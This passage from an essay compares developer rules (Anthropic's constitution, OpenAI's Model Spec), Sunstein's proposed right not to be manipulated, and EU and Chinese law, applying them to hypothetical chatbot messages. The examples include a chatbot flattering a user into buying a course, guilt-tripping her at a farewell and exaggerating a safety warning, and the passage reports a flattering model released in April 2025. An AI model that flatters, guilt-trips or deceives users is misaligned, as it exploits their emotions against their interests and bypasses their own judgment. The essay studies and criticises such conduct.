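Developers also write rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company is trying to train into its models. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These rules combine something close to Noggle's trickery account with the bypass account. They permit the reminder that other people on the road haven't agreed to the risk Owen is taking, but not the guilt trip at Petra's goodbye.

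The constitution also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch much hidden influence, but an open threat or guilt trip could pass it. Anthropic deals with those separately. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict and adapt it in many ways, but they may not have it manipulate users against their own interests, for instance through false urgency, threats or playing on emotions. Anthropic also asks Claude not to flatter people or try to maximize how much they use it.

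OpenAI revises the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, several times a year. Under the late 2025 versions, models were not to steer users through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts in pursuit of the model's own agenda. They were also to help people rather than flatter them, support users' ties to other people, and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

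Neither company makes an exception that would allow the exaggerated warning. Anthropic wants Claude basically never to tell a lie, even a white lie, and always to be willing to give basic safety information or point to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI asks its models to offer safety advice when someone may be in imminent danger, and to state their concerns clearly without making unfounded assumptions. However, OpenAI treats honesty toward users as a default that a user's explicit instructions can change, so Owen's sober request to "do whatever it takes" might carry some weight with its models.

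These rules are much stricter than the laws but less binding. Petra can't sue anyone for breaking them, and the company can rewrite them. They also describe how a developer wants its model to behave, and the model doesn't always behave that way. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI unintentionally released a model that flattered users.

### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein has argued for a legal right not to be manipulated, which would fall between a narrow ban and a developer's promise. In *Manipulation as Theft* (2022) he compared some manipulators to thieves because they take people's money or time without real consent, and he developed the case for a right in his 2025 book on manipulation. He acknowledges that such a right could easily be too vague or too broad. The law does not forbid lying as such, or unkindness, and people don't want courts to examine every flirtation. He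 therefore proposes starting with practices that are clearly manipulative and clearly harmful.

This helps explain why he is content with an approximate definition. A legislature that bans sign-up pages with hidden charges, or subscriptions that are nearly impossible to cancel, does not have to decide whether the nurse manipulated her patient into taking his heart medicine. China's rule about exits works the same way. But a list of banned practices lags behind software that can try thousands of new replies in a month, and a general definition is still useful for judging those new replies.

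Of the four messages, the two about the writing course best fit the comparison with theft, because they cost Petra money. The guilt trip takes an evening she might have given freely. The warning deprives Owen only of a drive he had no right to make in that state.

### Harm and method

The table gives the likely result for each message, taken once and by itself. It assumes that the Chinese rules apply to the service.

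| Message | EU ban | China's Measures | Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that sells the course | Probably allowed: the loss is too small | Probably banned if buying was unreasonable and cost her | Against the rules |
| Guilt at a farewell | Probably allowed, unless it forms part of a seriously harmful pattern | Banned if she has asked to exit | Against the rules |
| Denial of the refund message | Probably allowed: the loss is too small | Possibly banned | Against the rules |
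| Exaggerated warning to Owen | Allowed: no significant harm | Probably allowed | Against the rules |

The developers' rules mainly test the method, so they treat all four messages alike. The EU ban requires both a bad method and serious harm, so it covers none of them. A test of harm alone could also cover honest advice. Suppose a chatbot honestly explains the risks of a volatile fund to Petra, who understands them, invests, and loses her savings. This harms her far more than the guilt trip did, but neither the EU ban nor the developers' rules on manipulation would apply, because the chatbot did nothing to impair her decision.

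A test based on harm also makes a message's lawfulness depend on who reads it. Petra loses an evening because of "But go, if she matters more to you." The same message, sent every night for two years to someone who gradually stops seeing anyone else, could contribute to a serious depression. The Commission specifically says that exploiting lonely people can fall under Article 5(1)(a), although loneliness is not among the vulnerabilities (age, disability and social or economic situation) that Article 5(1)(b) protects. A company can't identify these effects from the message alone and would have to follow its users over months, but it can check for what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm before releasing the app.

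Regulators still have some reason to prefer the narrower test, because a fine of 7% of turnover is a heavy penalty for conduct that two experts might label differently. By contrast, a developer that wrongly treats a harmless compliment as flattery only makes its chatbot a little less warm than it could have been.
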